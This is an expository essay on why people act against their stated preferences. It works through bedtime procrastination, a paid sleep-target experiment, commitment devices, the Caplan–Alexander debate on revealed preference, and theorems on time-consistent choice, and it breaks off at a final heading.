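# When an agent's actions conflict with its stated values: what the inconsistency shows about its preferences

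## What it means for actions to conflict with stated values

People often act against values they profess, which leaves an observer with conflicting evidence about what they prefer. For example, a woman says that sleep matters to her, but at eleven that night she starts another episode of a series, though nothing is stopping her from going to bed. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and machine learning researchers have all studied such conflicts, because they all infer preferences from what agents report or do. They disagree about how far an observer should trust either kind of evidence.

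Sleep researchers call the woman's behaviour bedtime procrastination, a term that Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Bedtime procrastination* for failing to go to bed at the intended time when no external circumstances cause the delay. In a diary study by Kok and colleagues, described in Suh's *Why we postpone sleep* (2026), college students went to bed later than they intended on 54 percent of nights, and 99 percent of them did so at least once in two weeks.

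Does the late night contradict what the woman said? That depends on some definitions that ordinary speech leaves loose.

### Stated and revealed preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of one item relative to another, unlike a judgement about a single item, such as "sleep is good". A stated preference is a ranking that an agent reports in words, and a revealed preference is a ranking that an observer infers from what the agent chooses. Suppose someone says she would rather sleep eight hours than sleep six and watch another episode. If she watches the episode when she could have slept eight hours, an observer infers the opposite ranking. This is a pairwise inconsistency, in which an agent ranks x above y in one report or choice and y above x in another.

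A third option might be seven hours of sleep and a chapter of a novel. A preference order ranks all three options without gaps or cycles. A utility function gives higher numbers to the options the sleeper prefers. If the sleeper ranks eight hours first, the novel second and the episode third, the function could assign them 3, 2 and 1 or 300, 20 and 1, since only the order of the numbers matters.

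Economists test choices for consistency with the weak axiom of revealed preference. An agent satisfies it if, having chosen x when y was available, she never chooses y when x is available. Someone who goes to bed on Monday instead of watching an episode, then watches it on Tuesday instead of going to bed, breaks the axiom. Choices satisfy the axiom if and only if some complete and transitive ranking explains all of them, a result that Schenone (2023) calls foundational.

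That result assumes that the observer knows what the agent would choose from every possible menu, but real records are less complete. Suppose the sleeper picks bed over the episode on Monday, the episode over the novel on Tuesday, and the novel over bed on Wednesday. No pair of options comes up twice, so she has not broken the weak axiom, but no preference order fits all three choices. If she were also offered all three options at once, any choice would break the axiom. For incomplete records of what consumers buy, economists therefore use Afriat's theorem of 1967. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state it, the data fit the maximisation of a utility function exactly when they contain no revealed-preference cycle with a strict step. Other work measures how far a record falls short of any single order, including Apesteguia and Ballester's *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*.

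All of these tests apply to choices, so someone who stays up every night to watch another episode passes them. Her choices are consistent with one another and fit a utility function that values the episode more than two hours of sleep. The conflict appears only when an observer also considers what she says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to interpret such a statement. It can count as more behaviour, on a par with pressing play, or as an introspective report from someone with privileged access to her own mind.

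### Valuing sleep and preferring it

"I value sleep" is a different kind of statement from "I prefer eight hours of sleep to six hours and another episode". In a 1919 proposal in the logic of value, Brogan defined "good" as "better than its negation". On that reading, a woman who values sleep would rather sleep than not sleep, but she hasn't compared sleep with watching another episode.

In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches holds that a person who values something sees it as a source of reasons, and that this commitment is stable across occasions, while a passing preference may not be. This notion is richer than Brogan's and makes valuing more than a weak form of preferring. Other reasons can still outweigh the person's reasons to sleep on a given night.

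People can value something and still rank it below other things without contradicting themselves. In the National Sleep Foundation's *Sleep & Effectiveness are Linked, but Few Plan Their Sleep* (2018), 65 percent of American adults thought that sleep contributes to how effective they are the next day. The pollsters also asked which of five things mattered most to people personally. According to the foundation's *2018 Sleep in America Poll Shows Americans Failing to Prioritize Sleep* (2018), 35 percent named fitness and nutrition, 27 percent work, 17 percent hobbies, 10 percent sleep and 9 percent social life.

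A small utility function makes the point exactly. Let s be hours of sleep and e the number of episodes, and suppose the sleeper's utility is

u(s, e) = 10√s + 4e.

Every extra hour of sleep raises her utility, so she values sleep on any reasonable reading. Because of the square root, each further hour adds less than the one before. Suppose an episode, with the winding down after it, takes up two hours she could have slept. Going from eight hours of sleep to six lowers her utility by 3.8 units, and going from six to four lowers it by 4.5. Each episode adds 4, so she watches one and goes to bed. On a night when an episode would add only 3, less than the 3.8 she would lose, she goes straight to bed.

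Eight hours of sleep are worth seven times as much to this woman as an episode. She can truthfully say that sleep matters far more to her than television and still watch television, because she chooses between a little more sleep and a little more television, never between all of one and all of the other. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2024) build their surveys in *What Do People Want?* on the same idea, with "you getting enough sleep" as one of the things people trade off. In their framework, a person offered a small improvement in one of two aspects of life multiplies each aspect's marginal utility by the size of its improvement and picks the one with the larger product.

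### What a real contradiction requires

Staying up late contradicts outright what a person said about sleep only if her statement and her choice concern the same options, and she makes both at the same time and with the same information. Her statement must also be sincere and must rank the options. Most everyday cases fail at least one of these conditions.

Whether an action conflicts with a stated value depends partly on what options the agent had. Kroese and colleagues were right to limit their definition of bedtime procrastination to cases without external obstacles, since a parent with a crying infant can't choose to sleep for eight hours. In the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *Sleep Prioritization Survey* (2025) of 2,007 American adults, 42 percent said they put family or household responsibilities ahead of the recommended amount of sleep and 32 percent named a work or school schedule,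 compared with 26 percent for time on the phone and 23 percent for binge-watching. Respondents who stay up late for any of these are acting in line with what they said. A person's body can also limit their options. The diary study *Why Don’t You Go to Bed on Time?* proposes chronotype, a person's inclination towards early or late hours, as an alternative explanation to weak self-regulation. An evening type who goes to bed at eleven may lie awake for an hour.

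What an option involves also depends on the circumstances, including what else is available. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken an apple if there had also been an orange. She breaks the weak axiom, but nobody would call her confused, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple when other fruit is left. Likewise, going to bed while a friend is visiting means leaving a guest alone. But an observer who can redescribe the options at will can explain away any inconsistency, so a redescription needs some support beyond the fact that it makes the agent consistent.

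A choice reveals a preference among outcomes only if the chooser knows what the outcomes are, as Manski (2004) points out. Lehtinen (2013), reviewing the philosopher Daniel Hausman's work on preference, says more broadly that choices are reliable evidence when the observer knows the agent's beliefs and constraints reasonably well. For example, a woman who mistakenly thinks she functions perfectly on six hours of sleep may stay up to watch another episode even though she prefers to be alert the next day.

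She may also learn something between speaking and acting. Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, worked out how much conflict this alone can produce, assuming that people answer questions about their future as well as anyone could with the information they have at the time. If the sleeper's true chance of being in bed by eleven is 51 percent, her best answer to "Will you be in bed by eleven?" is yes. If she gives that answer every day, she will be wrong on 49 percent of nights without having made a forecasting error. Similarly, if a student's intended bedtime is her best guess, as likely to prove too early as too late, she will be late on half of all nights even if she forecasts perfectly well. The Kok figure of 54 percent is not much higher than that, so it looks less damning.

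But new information can explain only some of the cases in which people don't do what they predicted. On Manski's assumptions, at least half of the people who predict that they will do something should do it, unless some event has affected all of them at once. In a large American survey of recent high-school graduates, only about 15 percent of those who expected to be taking vocational courses a year later were taking them. Without such a shared event, new information cannot account for a gap that large.

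The statement and the choice must come from the same time, so an afternoon's statement cannot be compared with a midnight choice. The sleeper may give extra weight to whatever happens now (present bias), or she may discover only at bedtime how much she wants the episode (a taste shock). DesRoches discusses Joe, who takes cake over fruit when the cafeteria displays the cake prominently and later regrets it in front of the mirror. Infante and colleagues, whom DesRoches cites, ask why Joe's judgement at the mirror should be the authority on what he prefers. The difference between his two judgements does not by itself make the one at the cafeteria a mistake.

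Finally, the statement has to be a sincere ranking of the options, all things considered. "Sleep is better for me" ranks them by health alone, and philosophers call a ranking in one respect a partial preference. In a closely related study, *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave respondents fully specified choices and asked which option they would choose and which would leave them with greater well-being. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 with about 7.5 hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours. The two answers usually matched, but they sometimes differed in systematic ways. A person who says "the first job would make me happier" and takes the second has contradicted herself only if she cares about nothing except her own happiness.

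### The statement and the choice as evidence

Since the strict conditions so rarely hold together, an observer does better to ask how strongly an agent's words and actions each count as evidence for a hypothesis that neither settles by definition. Here the hypothesis is that the sleeper prefers eight hours of sleep to six hours and another episode, where "prefers" refers to an underlying preference that she reports and acts on imperfectly. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) similarly distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of what a person does, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests.

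Suppose the observer starts with even odds, and makes four assumptions with invented but plausible numbers. A person who prefers sleep says "sleep" with probability 0.95. A person who prefers the episode says it anyway with probability 0.6, because it is the respectable answer. A person who prefers sleep stays up on a given night with probability 0.3, and a person who prefers the episode does so with probability 0.9. By Bayes' rule the observer multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of probabilities for each observation:

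1 × (0.95 / 0.6) × (0.3 / 0.9) ≈ 0.53

Odds of 0.53 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 0.35. The statement alone would have raised the probability that she prefers sleep from 0.5 to 0.61, and the late night then lowers it to 0.35. So the observer should lean slightly towards thinking that she prefers the episode.

If people who prefer sleep stay up with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3, the same statement and late night imply a probability of about 0.55 that the person prefers sleep, so the observer should lean the other way. The two preferences are equally likely when this error rate is about 0.57. Using the students' 54 percent as the error rate would give a probability of 0.49, though this is a rough estimate because some of them may have had good reasons to stay up. The observer's conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about how often people fail to do what they prefer, which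 can't be determined from one late night.

Two familiar positions correspond to extreme values of these numbers. Some economists hold that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. On their view, a person who prefers sleep never stays up when both options are open, so the 0.3 becomes zero and one late night proves that the person prefers staying up. An observer who takes people entirely at their word sets the 0.6 to zero, and then no number of late nights makes any difference. Economists have usually dismissed self-reports. Beshears and colleagues agree that reports cannot be taken at face value, but they object to ignoring them, and note that the wish to impress can influence what people do as well as what they say. They seem right, since a ratio of 0.95 to 0.6 is still evidence, though weak.

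Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the statement and the choice are independent given the preference. Among people who prefer sleep, those who stay up must be just as likely to say that sleep matters as those who go to bed, and the same must hold among people who prefer the episode. This could easily be false, since people may talk about sleep most on the morning after a late night. But the assumption makes little difference for a single pair of statement and choice. If the four probabilities stay fixed and the correlation between statement and choice within each group varies as far as it can, the answer of 0.35 moves only between 0.29 and 0.38.

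Whether the nights are independent matters far more. Suppose the sleeper stays up five nights running. If each night is a separate draw, the observer multiplies the odds that she prefers sleep by 0.3/0.9 five times, and the probability falls to 0.006. But if one standing cause, such as a habit of leaving the television on, produces all five late nights, they give the observer no more information than one night would.

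| Chance that a person who prefers sleep stays up | One late night, or five with a single cause | Five independent late nights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | below 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

*Probability that the sleeper prefers sleep, given that she says so and stays up.*

The truth presumably lies between the last two columns. Suppose a quarter of the people who prefer sleep have a habit that keeps them up nine nights in ten, while the rest stay up one night in ten. Their average chance of staying up is still 0.3, and after one late night the probability that a person prefers sleep is still 0.35. After five late nights it is 0.28, and it stays there even after fifty. By then the observer has ruled out the people who prefer sleep and don't have the habit. Those who have it stay up exactly as often as the people who prefer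 the episode, so the observer can't tell the two groups apart by watching more nights.

Retirement saving is a real case with the same structure. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the default for new employees. When employees had to sign up for the savings plan, between 25 and 43 percent had enrolled six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86 and 96 percent were enrolled at six months. An employee who has not signed up after six months has passed up the chance on well over a hundred working days. If each day were an independent choice, this would be overwhelming evidence that the employee does not want to save. But most such employees would have stayed in the plan if they had started in it, so inertia explains much of their failure to sign up. Beshears and colleagues make the general point that averaging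 over many choices removes errors only when their mean is near zero, so errors that all lean the same way remain.

To get further, the observer has to know why the sleeper stayed up. In the Kok study the most common reason students gave was losing track of time (32.6 percent), followed by wanting time for themselves (20 percent). Losing track of time looks like an error, whereas wanting an hour to oneself looks like a preference, and from outside the two nights are identical. The candidate explanations are these:

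- She prefers the episode, and her statement was politeness or a general remark in favour of sleep.
- She gives extra weight to whatever is immediate.
- She learned only at bedtime how much the episode was worth to her.
- She spoke in one situation and acted in a very different one.
- She wants the episode and wishes that she did not.
- She made a mistake, either at random or through a bias that recurs every night.

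## Students who want more sleep and stay up late

One statement and one late night are not enough to tell these explanations apart. For *Why Don't We Sleep Enough?* (2022; published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025), Avery, Giuntella and Jiao gathered much more evidence about each person. They tracked the sleep of 508 students, 163 in Oxford and 345 in Pittsburgh, asked them how much they wanted and expected to sleep, and paid some of them to go to bed on time.

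### The experiment

The students wore a Fitbit, a wristband that records sleep, for eight weeks in the first five rounds of the study and fifteen weeks in the sixth and last. The researchers advertised the study as one of wearable devices and general health, so that students would be less inclined to sleep well just to please them. For the first two weeks, everyone only wore the device.

Three paid weeks followed. Each Monday, students in the treatment group chose a bedtime between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. and a sleep duration between seven and nine hours for that night through Thursday night. A night was a success if the student fell asleep by the chosen time and slept at least the chosen number of hours. In the main version at Pittsburgh, a student began each paid week with $15, gained $3.75 for each success and lost $3.75 for each failure, a difference of $7.50 per night between succeeding and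 failing. Only one of the three weeks, picked at random, counted towards the final payment, so a successful night was worth $2.50 on average. In three of the rounds, the researchers also randomly assigned some students to a control group, which wore the device but earned nothing for sleeping.

Before the payments began, only 43 percent of participants slept between seven and nine hours, while more than 90 percent gave an ideal above seven. Comparing these figures probably exaggerates the conflict somewhat, because the 43 percent matches the share of nights in the paper's data, not the share of students, and a student who averages seven and a half hours still has some short nights. The averages are easier to compare. The students' ideal was 7.9 hours, and their Fitbits recorded 6.9.

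An hour's gap does not by itself show a contradiction because, as Avery and colleagues point out, students may have named the amount they would sleep if nothing else needed doing. But 92 percent of the treated students said the target ranges were in line with what was best for them. In the last round, 82 percent of students who had missed their ideal bedtime reported some regret. Someone who stays up to work on an essay and thinks it was worth it has no obvious reason to regret the late night.

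### A plan to sleep that fails at night

Avery and colleagues attribute much of the gap to present bias. Economists usually model it with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a formula that *A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* traces to Phelps and Pollak. As *A triple test* sets it out, a person values a course of action at

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

Here u₀ is utility now, u₁ is utility one period later, and so on. The ordinary discount factor δ shrinks utility a little more with each period of delay. The factor β shrinks all future utility by the same proportion, so a β below 1 means present bias.

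Suppose the episode is worth 5 to the student while she watches it and the next day's tiredness is worth −8. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. In the morning, both are in the future, so she values watching at 0.5 × (5 − 8) = −1.5 and plans to sleep. At eleven at night, the episode is immediate and only the tiredness is discounted, so she values watching at 5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 and stays up. She sincerely planned to sleep, and by night she prefers to stay up, although her estimates of the pleasure and the tiredness are the same at both times.

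Ordinary discounting can't produce this reversal. With β at 1 and δ at 0.9, staying up for the episode is worth 5 − 7.2 = −2.2 at night and 0.9 × −2.2 = −1.98 a period earlier. Delay brings the total closer to zero but never changes its sign. Present bias reverses only some plans. With a next-day loss of 8, β at 0.5 and δ at 1, the student breaks her plan only if the episode is worth between 4 and 8. If it is worth less than 4, she goes to bed as planned, and if it is worth more than 8, she plans to stay up in the first place.

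A student's behavior depends a lot on whether she expects to change her mind at bedtime. Economists call a present-biased person sophisticated if she correctly predicts her later choices, and naive if she expects to stick to her plan. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) showed that foresight doesn't always help. Sophisticated people put off unpleasant tasks less than naive people do. But if they can do something enjoyable only once, they do it even sooner than naive people do, because they know they wouldn't hold out for a better time.

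Another student has no present bias. She also values the episode at 5 but loses only 4 the next day, so her sum at night is 5 − 4 = 1, the same as the sleeper's.

| Student | Plan in the morning | Forecast for tonight | Action | Next-day reward needed to get her to bed | Accepts a penalty for staying up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Stay up | Stay up | Stays up | More than 1 | No |
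| Present-biased and sophisticated | Sleep | Stay up | Stays up | More than 2 | Yes, if it is large enough to work |
| Present-biased and naive | Sleep | Sleep | Stays up | More than 2 | Indifferent, since she expects never to pay it |

*Three students who all watch the episode.*

An observer who sees only that these three students stayed up late can't tell them apart. Their plans distinguish the first from the other two, and their forecasts distinguish the sophisticated student from the naive one. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) turn this into a general test that compares how people want to behave, expect to behave and actually behave. All three match for a person without present bias. A sophisticated person correctly expects how she will behave but wants to behave differently. For someone who only partly foresees her lapses, all three differ.

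### What the students expected

The students' answers look like the last of these patterns. In the final round, the researchers paid students for accurately predicting their sleep over the first two weeks. On average, the students predicted 7.5 hours and slept 6.9. Students in the last two rounds gave an average ideal of about 7.8 hours, so they expected to fall short of it by roughly a quarter of an hour but fell short by almost an hour.

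The share of students who were too optimistic about how many nights they would meet their targets did not fall with experience. It was 70 percent in both the first and third paid weeks. Among students who averaged under seven hours of sleep, 47 percent said they usually slept at least half an hour more than their Fitbit recorded, compared with 11 percent of those who slept longer. Fitbit errors may explain some of this difference, because a device that misses an hour of sleep can both place a student among the short sleepers and make her report look inflated.

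These mistakes make the students' behaviour weaker evidence of what they prefer. If a student thinks she gets seven and a half hours of sleep, her short nights do not show that she has weighed the loss of sleep and accepted it. But at midnight she knows that she is staying up late that night, even if she underestimates how often she does it.

The forecasts don't prove present bias either, because people also underestimate how long things take. When Avery and colleagues asked students why they had missed their targets, 32 percent said they had been finishing something that took longer than expected, but only 5 percent gave this as their main reason.

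As a more direct check, Avery and colleagues measured each student's present bias separately in a lab session. The most present-biased quarter of students were 16 percent less likely to report sleeping seven to nine hours, but the researchers call these estimates largely imprecise.

### What the students did for money

In the rounds with a control group, paying students made them about five percentage points more likely to sleep between seven and nine hours, from a base of 42 percent, and about four points less likely to sleep under six hours. They went to bed about 25 minutes earlier. But they also got up earlier, so their average sleep rose by only five to seven minutes, and that estimate is imprecise. After the payments stopped, they were still about four points more likely to sleep seven to nine hours. In the last round, this effect lasted six weeks, until classes ended.

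Some students in the last round set the same targets without any payment, and their sleep did not improve significantly. The paid students slept significantly longer than the unpaid students, so the money had an effect beyond that of setting a target.

The paid students' diaries show that their daily screen time fell by about 40 minutes, mainly because they spent less time on videos and online games. They didn't cut their time with friends or the hours they spent studying, working or exercising. This makes it less likely that essays were keeping them up on the nights when payment made a difference. But 40 minutes is far more than the gain in sleep, so either most of the time went to something else or the diaries, which about a fifth of participants didn't fill in, are imprecise.

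Unlike the students' statements and late nights alone, their response to payment shows that some of them could have gone to bed earlier and that a few dollars outweighed whatever kept them up. It does not show which of the three students in the table they resemble, since all three would go to bed earlier for a large enough reward.

The economist Bryan Caplan draws a stronger conclusion from this kind of evidence. In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), he argues that most of what psychiatrists call mental illness consists of unusual preferences, whereas most physical illness limits what a person can do. For hard cases he proposes a "Gun-to-the-Head Test". If a change in incentives changes what someone does, then he could have acted differently all along and preferred not to. For example, a threat can make an alcoholic put down his drink, though it can't make a paralysed man walk. Caplan also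 cites research in which many heavy users of drugs and alcohol abstained for moderate payments. He thinks alcoholics have a motive to profess regret, because it is "an excellent way to deflect social and legal sanctions". His later reply, *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, compares such statements to telling a host "I can't come to your party" when one doesn't want to go.

Caplan's argument applies easily to bedtimes, though he was not writing about them. By his reasoning, the students went to bed earlier when they were paid to, so they could have done so before, and they stayed up because they preferred their videos. Many of them would agree, since 47.5 percent said the main reason they had missed their targets was that they had chosen to do something they preferred.

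In *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks that the gunpoint test would wrongly count symptoms of illness as preferences. He recalls scratching himself constantly when he had shingles, though he would have stopped at gunpoint. A threat would also get someone with a migraine into a bright, noisy room, but nobody concludes that a migraine is a preference for dark, quiet rooms. He proposes a model in which the brain acts on the strongest of its competing motives. A mother wants to attend her child's wedding with strength 100, but a migraine makes her want to stay in her room with strength 200, so she misses it. If someone threatens to shoot her unless she goes, her fear of death adds 9,999 to her motive for going, and she goes. The threat changes which motive is stronger, but it doesn't show whether she endorses the one that would otherwise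 have kept her in her room.

Alexander is right about this, and the table shows the same thing with smaller numbers. Caplan can infer from a student's response to payment that she could have gone to bed and that at bedtime she preferred not to, but he can't infer that she preferred the late night when she made her plan. He partly concedes this when he writes that hyperbolic discounting, which is closely related to the formula above, might fit a moderate drug user who "wants to quit". A student who regrets most of her late nights is more like that user than like Caplan's hard-core addict, who only wants to be left alone.

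The sleep data also limit both arguments. Payment changed only a small share of nights, and another 47.5 percent of students gave external conditions, such as homework or caring for someone, as their main reason for missing a target. Those nights may reflect real constraints, although offering someone a few dollars is a much weaker test than threatening them with a gun. Alexander's model also needs independent evidence of which motive a person endorses. Without it, an observer could claim that whichever motive she didn't act on was her true goal. Among the students who missed their ideal bedtime, 17.6 percent said they never regretted it, and Caplan's description may be correct for them.

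### Students who tied their own hands

What people say they want is harder to dismiss as talk when they make sacrifices for it. Alexander's *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* describes an alcoholic who attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, binges once and then attempts suicide out of shame. If he simply preferred drinking, he would hardly have attended meetings for three years just to hide it. Economists look for milder evidence of the same kind in commitment devices, which people use to restrict or penalise their own later choices.

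The sleep targets could work as a commitment device. A student who cared only about the money would always have chosen the easiest targets, a 1 a.m. bedtime and seven hours of sleep, because stricter ones paid no more and were easier to miss. Yet about 60 percent of treated students chose stricter targets at least once, and 20 percent did so every week. These students missed their targets more than half the time. On 32.6 percent of nights, they missed a payment that the easiest targets would have earned them. At $7.50 a night for four nights, that comes to about $10 for a week that counted.

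People may choose a commitment that often fails because they foresee their present bias but underestimate it. Suppose the student thinks her β is 0.6 when it is really 0.5. She expects to stay up without a penalty, since she predicts that the net value of watching the episode will be 5 − 0.6 × 8 = 0.2. She accepts a penalty of 1, payable the next day, because she thinks it will make that value negative (5 − 0.6 × 9 = −0.4). At bedtime the value is actually 5 − 0.5 × 9 = 0.5, so she watches the episode and pays the penalty.

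Avery and colleagues sent the weekly survey, in which students chose their target bedtimes, at random times between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. Students who received it before noon were 8.6 percentage points more likely to choose a bedtime earlier than 1 a.m. We would expect this from present bias if the coming night feels further away in the morning. But students may also just be more tired in the morning, and a change of mind during the day rarely establishes present bias on its own.

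A more serious objection is that people accept commitments for reasons unrelated to self-control. They may misjudge the offer, or feel that they ought to accept it. Carrera and colleagues tested this by offering 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. Depending on the threshold, between 32 and 64 percent took the conditional offer, even though it could never pay more than the unconditional one. The researchers also offered $80 on condition that members went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 percent accepted. In a later version of the paper, they report that about half of the people who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less, though few can have wanted to do both.

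The gym researchers had a second measure of whether members wanted to change their own behaviour. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay more than that for the incentive, she must also value the extra visits it will lead her to make. On average, members valued an additional visit by their future selves at $1.78 to $3.00, so they had some awareness of a self-control problem. But members who showed more awareness on this measure were no more likely to take the commitment contracts.

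Avery and colleagues didn't offer a contract for sleeping less, so they can't measure noise in the same way, but they do have some answers to the objection. The easiest bedtime and the easiest duration were at opposite ends of their lists, so a habit of picking the first or last option would not produce strict choices on both. In a survey after the last round, 92 percent of the students who had chosen strict targets said they did it to motivate themselves, and only 2 percent said they wanted to please the researchers. The 2 percent figure is weak evidence, since a student who wants to please researchers is unlikely to tell them so.

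In the same survey, only 60 percent of these students knew that a stricter target might cost them money. If that share held in every round, about 36 percent of treated students knowingly took the risk, not 60 percent. When the researchers offered some students a contract with the same rewards and an explicit fine for each missed night, just 7 percent took it. That figure probably underestimates how many students wanted to bind themselves, because a student can want help with her bedtime and still fear a fine on a night when she has to work late. It is also so small that most of the students who took the contract may have done so by mistake.

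Caplan treats this weak demand as evidence for his view. If models of divided selves mattered in practice, he writes, stickK.com, a website where people stake money on their goals, would be a technology giant. But present-biased people often have good reason not to commit. In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, Laibson (2015) calculated that the drawbacks of commitment, including the loss of flexibility when circumstances change, often outweigh the benefits people expect from it. Present-biased people may also not realise that they need commitment. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the average gym member had a β of 0.55 but believed it to be 0.84. With those values the sleeper would still stay up, since 5 − 0.55 × 8 = 0.6, but in the morning she would expect the sum to be 5 − 0.84 × 8 = −1.72. She would therefore be confident of going to bed on time and see no benefit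 in a penalty.

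## Snack choices that change when the day comes

Present bias is one reason a sincere plan might fail. Another is a taste shock, as when an episode ends on a cliffhanger and a student wants the next one far more than she expected to that morning. To separate the two, researchers have often asked people to choose twice from the same options, once in advance and once when the moment arrives. One much-cited experiment did this with snacks.

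Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose either fruit (an apple or a banana) or an unhealthy snack (a chocolate bar, crisps or nuts), and the researchers promised to bring it at a set time a week later. When they returned, they asked everyone again what they wanted, without mentioning the first choice. Many people felt they should take what they had first picked, so the researchers reminded them that they could have anything.

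A week ahead, 99 of the 200 chose fruit. On the day, about 70 of those 99 switched to an unhealthy snack, while only 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. The share choosing fruit fell from about 50 percent to 17 percent. Economists who cite the study tend to round the second figure to 20.

A lopsided change like this is usually taken as proof of time inconsistency. The argument is that if people's appetites simply varied from day to day, about as many would switch to fruit as away from it. Read and van Leeuwen called their participants "dynamically inconsistent" and explained the change by the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure.

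The researchers also addressed the possibility that people were just hungrier the second time. They approached people either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, and varied the time separately for each of the two weeks. Among those who chose right after lunch both times, the share choosing fruit still fell from 74 percent to about 30 percent, so a general difference in hunger is an unlikely explanation. But each person's appetite could still have varied in ways they didn't foresee.

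### A consistent person who changes her mind

Unforeseen variation turns out to be enough. In an example from Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, a person has a 20 percent chance of feeling gorged on the day. If she does, the unhealthy snack is worth 5 less to her than the healthy one. Otherwise it is worth 1 more. A week ahead she doesn't know which it will be, so the expected difference is

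0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2

and she orders the fruit. When the day comes, she will want the chocolate bar four times out of five, and she takes it. She has no present bias, and both of her choices are the best she can make with what she knows at the time.

If everyone were like her, everyone would order fruit. To match the actual results, Strack and Taubinsky assume that 38 percent of people are like her and that the other 62 percent already know how they will feel. People who know order fruit only if they are going to feel gorged. The share ordering fruit is then 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50 percent, and the share eating it is 20 percent. About 30 percent of people switch from fruit to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way. (Strack and Taubinsky's working paper gives 38 percent for the switchers, but a fifth of the people who didn't know turn out to feel gorged and keep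 their fruit.)

The example works because a choice shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly. Ordering fruit protects her from the one day in five when chocolate would be very unpleasant. An observer who counts choices gives that day no more weight than any other.

### What plans and choices can rule out

Strack and Taubinsky then show that the problem is very general. Their data set consists of the agent's one ranking of the options at time 0, when she plans, and her possible rankings at time 1, when she can revise, with the probability of each. No real experiment provides this much, since an observer would have to watch the same situation endlessly to learn the exact probabilities.

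They then ask whether a time-consistent expected-utility maximiser could have produced the data. Let a state ω be whatever the agent learns between the two dates, such as how hungry she is, and let f(ω) be its probability. Her utility from option x in that state is u(x, ω). At time 1 she knows the state and prefers x to y if u(x, ω) is greater than u(y, ω). At time 0 she doesn't know it, and she prefers x to y if

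Σ f(ω)u(x, ω) > Σ f(ω)u(y, ω).

The data are consistent with this model if some function u satisfies both conditions for every ranking the observer has.

Suppose the agent plans to eat fruit but on the day prefers chocolate in every possible state. Expected value cannot explain her plan, because chocolate is better whatever happens. Strack and Taubinsky call this a simple dominance violation. Formally, there are options x (here, chocolate) and y (fruit) such that she ranks y at least as high as x at time 0 and x at least as high as y in every state at time 1, and at least one of these preferences is strict.

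Their Theorem 1 covers options that can be placed along a line, such as bedtimes, and time-1 rankings that are strict and single-peaked. A ranking is single-peaked if, of any three options in order, the middle one is never the worst. Someone whose best bedtime is eleven, for example, likes midnight better than one o'clock. With only two options, the condition holds automatically. The theorem has two parts:

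- The data are consistent with time-consistent expected utility if and only if they contain no cyclic dominance violation.
- If the time-0 ranking is complete, they are consistent if and only if they contain no simple dominance violation.

A cyclic violation matters only when the observer has an incomplete ranking. Suppose the agent preferred option 4 to option 2 and option 1 to option 3 at time 0, but always prefers option 2 to option 1 and option 3 to option 4 at time 1. No pair comes up twice, so there is no simple violation. But 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, which is a cycle, so no utility function can fit all four preferences.

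For two options, the second part takes only a line of algebra. Say the agent plans to choose A and actually chooses it with probability q. Suppose B is worth 1 more than A when she chooses B, and A is worth v more than B when she chooses A. Her plan is optimal if qv is greater than 1 − q, that is, if

v > (1 − q)/q.

Some value of v satisfies this whenever q is above zero. Only if she never chooses A is there no such number.

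With more options, the proof is harder. If no utility function fits, a geometric argument shows that the plan and the later choices imply opposite rankings of some two lotteries over the options. One lottery is at least as good as the other under every utility function that fits the plan, and the reverse holds under every function that fits the later choices, with one of these preferences strict. Strack and Taubinsky then look at the option the agent ranks last at time 0. If it beats some other option in every state at time 1, that is a simple violation. If not, single-peakedness lets the observer lower its expected utility as far as he likes without changing that of any other option. The option therefore can't be part of the conflict, so he can drop it and repeat the argument with the rest. He must eventually reach a simple violation.

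Theorem 2 adds the assumption that utility is strictly concave, as it would be if each extra hour of sleep were worth less than the one before. The data then fit if and only if the rankings at both dates are single-peaked and there is no simple dominance violation. The assumption therefore gives the observer only one more way to reject consistency, which is to find a plan with two peaks. A student has such a plan if she prefers both ten o'clock and midnight to eleven.

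When options have no natural order, as with several different meals, the data can be inconsistent even if no pair of options shows it. With two states, this requires at least six options. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment on revised plans whose data contain a simple or cyclic violation. In the published version (2026), they conclude that such experiments need stronger assumptions than researchers may have realised.

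### Evidence that falls short of proof

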